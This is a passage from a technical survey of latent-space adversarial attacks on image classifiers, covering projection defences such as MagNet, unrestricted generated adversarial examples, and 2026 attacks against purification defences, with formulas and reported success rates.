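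The permitted changes were fairly large. Taken literally, the limit in the formula allows an L2 size of about $0.0051 \times 784 \approx 4.0$, while Carlini and Wagner needed a mean of only 2.25 to get past MagNet on the same dataset. But the limit matches the average size in the attack by Athalye and colleagues, so a looser limit does not explain the drop from 55% to 3%.

### Why searching codes works

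Searching over latent codes instead of pixels is easier for an attacker because a code has far fewer numbers than an image. The images this search finds also already lie on the manifold that the defence projects onto, so the projection removes little.

Jalal and colleagues turn this into a general test of projection defences. Suppose that a real image $x$ lies within $\eta$ of its projection $G(z)$, and that an attacked version $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, also lies within $\eta$ of its projection $G(z')$. By the triangle inequality,

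$$\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le \eta + \varepsilon + \eta = 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

So if an attack succeeds on a real image, the generator's range must contain two images at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart that the classifier labels differently. A defender can search for such pairs without starting from any real image. If no such pair exists, no attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change the system's answer, even when the projection is inaccurate.

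The converse does not hold, because a pair may be unrelated to any real image or may straddle a genuine boundary between classes. On CelebA, 57% of the valid pairs received different labels from a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Many differed in features such as facial hair and combined features of both classes, so the label change was not always a clear mistake. None of the pairs changed the complete system's answer, again because the projection was imperfect.

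Such pairs are also useful for training. Jalal and colleagues took an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and alternated its usual training with short rounds on pairs from a generative model, rather than placing that model in front of the classifier as a defence. Under white-box attacks with changes of L2 size up to 1.5, the classifier's accuracy on the test digits rose from 89.9% to 96.3%.

### Images without an original

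All of these attacks start from a real image and stay near it. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial examples from scratch. They used a GAN whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes a class as well as a code, along with an extra classifier $c$ that learns to recognise the classes. To make an image that people see as class $y$ but the target classifier $f$ labels $t$, the attacker minimises

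$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

The first term raises the probability of the wrong label. The second keeps the $m$ numbers of the code near a random starting point $z^0$, so that different runs produce different images. The third keeps the image in class $y$, as judged by the extra classifier.

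That last check is not enough by itself because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, a classifier can confidently recognise an image that looks unrealistic to people. Song and colleagues therefore showed each image to five people, who could choose a class or say that the image belonged to none, and took the majority answer.

The new attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time against two MNIST classifiers with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that changes below a given size cannot raise the error rate above a set limit. For changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, those limits were 35.0% and 5.8% respectively. The results do not contradict the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images.

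The scores measure how often people agreed that an image showed the intended digit. Every image in the test had already fooled the classifier, because the attack kept only those that did. People agreed only about half the time for the digit 1, and more than 96% of the time for 8. Overall, roughly one image in eight or nine was not a valid adversarial example, even though it came from the generator.

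These images give a defence like MagNet no perturbation to detect and no original to restore. If a generated 3 is convincing, an autoencoder trained on digits will probably reproduce it closely, so the classifier receives much the same image. Song and colleagues did not test this, since they attacked certified and adversarially trained classifiers.

### Latent-space attacks in 2026

Recent attacks apply the same idea to photographs. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes a photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, adjusts the code to fool a substitute classifier, and decodes the result. At each step it averages the loss over random resizing and cropping, and it regularly smooths the change to the code to suppress artefacts. A penalty discourages pixel changes of more than 16 brightness levels.

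With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the examples fooled nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven other attacks. The advantage was greater against defences that clean the image first. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Defence | Best of the seven other attacks | Latent Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 77.4 | 91.3 |
| NRP | 57.7 | 77.3 |
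| DiffPure | 35.5 | 63.9 |

Shaar and colleagues explain that the decoder turns changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture, which are hard to separate from the picture's content. Other low-frequency attacks on diffusion purifiers have succeeded, which fits this explanation.

Part of the advantage may come from larger changes to the image. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels, which exceeds the intended limit of 16. The penalty discourages changes above that limit but does not prevent them.

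The images also don't look very natural. Eight people judged whether single pictures were original or modified, and they called 91.5% of the clean photographs original but only 19.0% of the attacked ones. An image can therefore come from a decoder trained on a huge collection of photographs and still look modified to most viewers. The attack is strong evidence against defences that rely on cleaning, but much weaker evidence about the true manifold.

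Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, regard the generator's range as a handicap for the attacker. It often contains no adversarial image close to the original, and decoding blurs fine detail. Their attack searches the codes but applies only the difference to the photograph. If $z_0$ is the code of the original $x_0$, the adversarial image is

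$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_0)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, and the decoder gives 0.47 for the original code and 0.52 for the altered one. The attack adds only the difference between the two outputs, 0.05, which sets the pixel to 0.55 without adding the decoder's own error of 0.03.

The attacker sees only the target's predicted label. After 5,000 queries against an ImageNet ResNet-50, the adversarial images had a structural similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The best of four pixel-based attacks reached 0.860. The higher similarity more likely comes from keeping the photograph's own detail than from a larger search space, which Khine and colleagues give as part of the explanation. They describe a space with up to twice as many dimensions as the code, but the code $z_0$ is fixed for any given photograph, so the attacker still varies only $z$ and gains no dimensions.

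These images are generally outside the generator's range, which might seem to give a detector something to find. But rearranging the formula gives

$$x' - G(z) = x_0 - G(z_0)$$

If no pixel value is clipped at 0 or 1, the adversarial image $x'$ is exactly as far from $G(z)$ as the original photograph is from its reconstruction $G(z_0)$. The distance from $x'$ to the closest image in the generator's range is therefore no greater than that. A detector that measures this distance will usually accept $x'$ if its threshold is high enough to allow for the generator's typical error on ordinary photographs.
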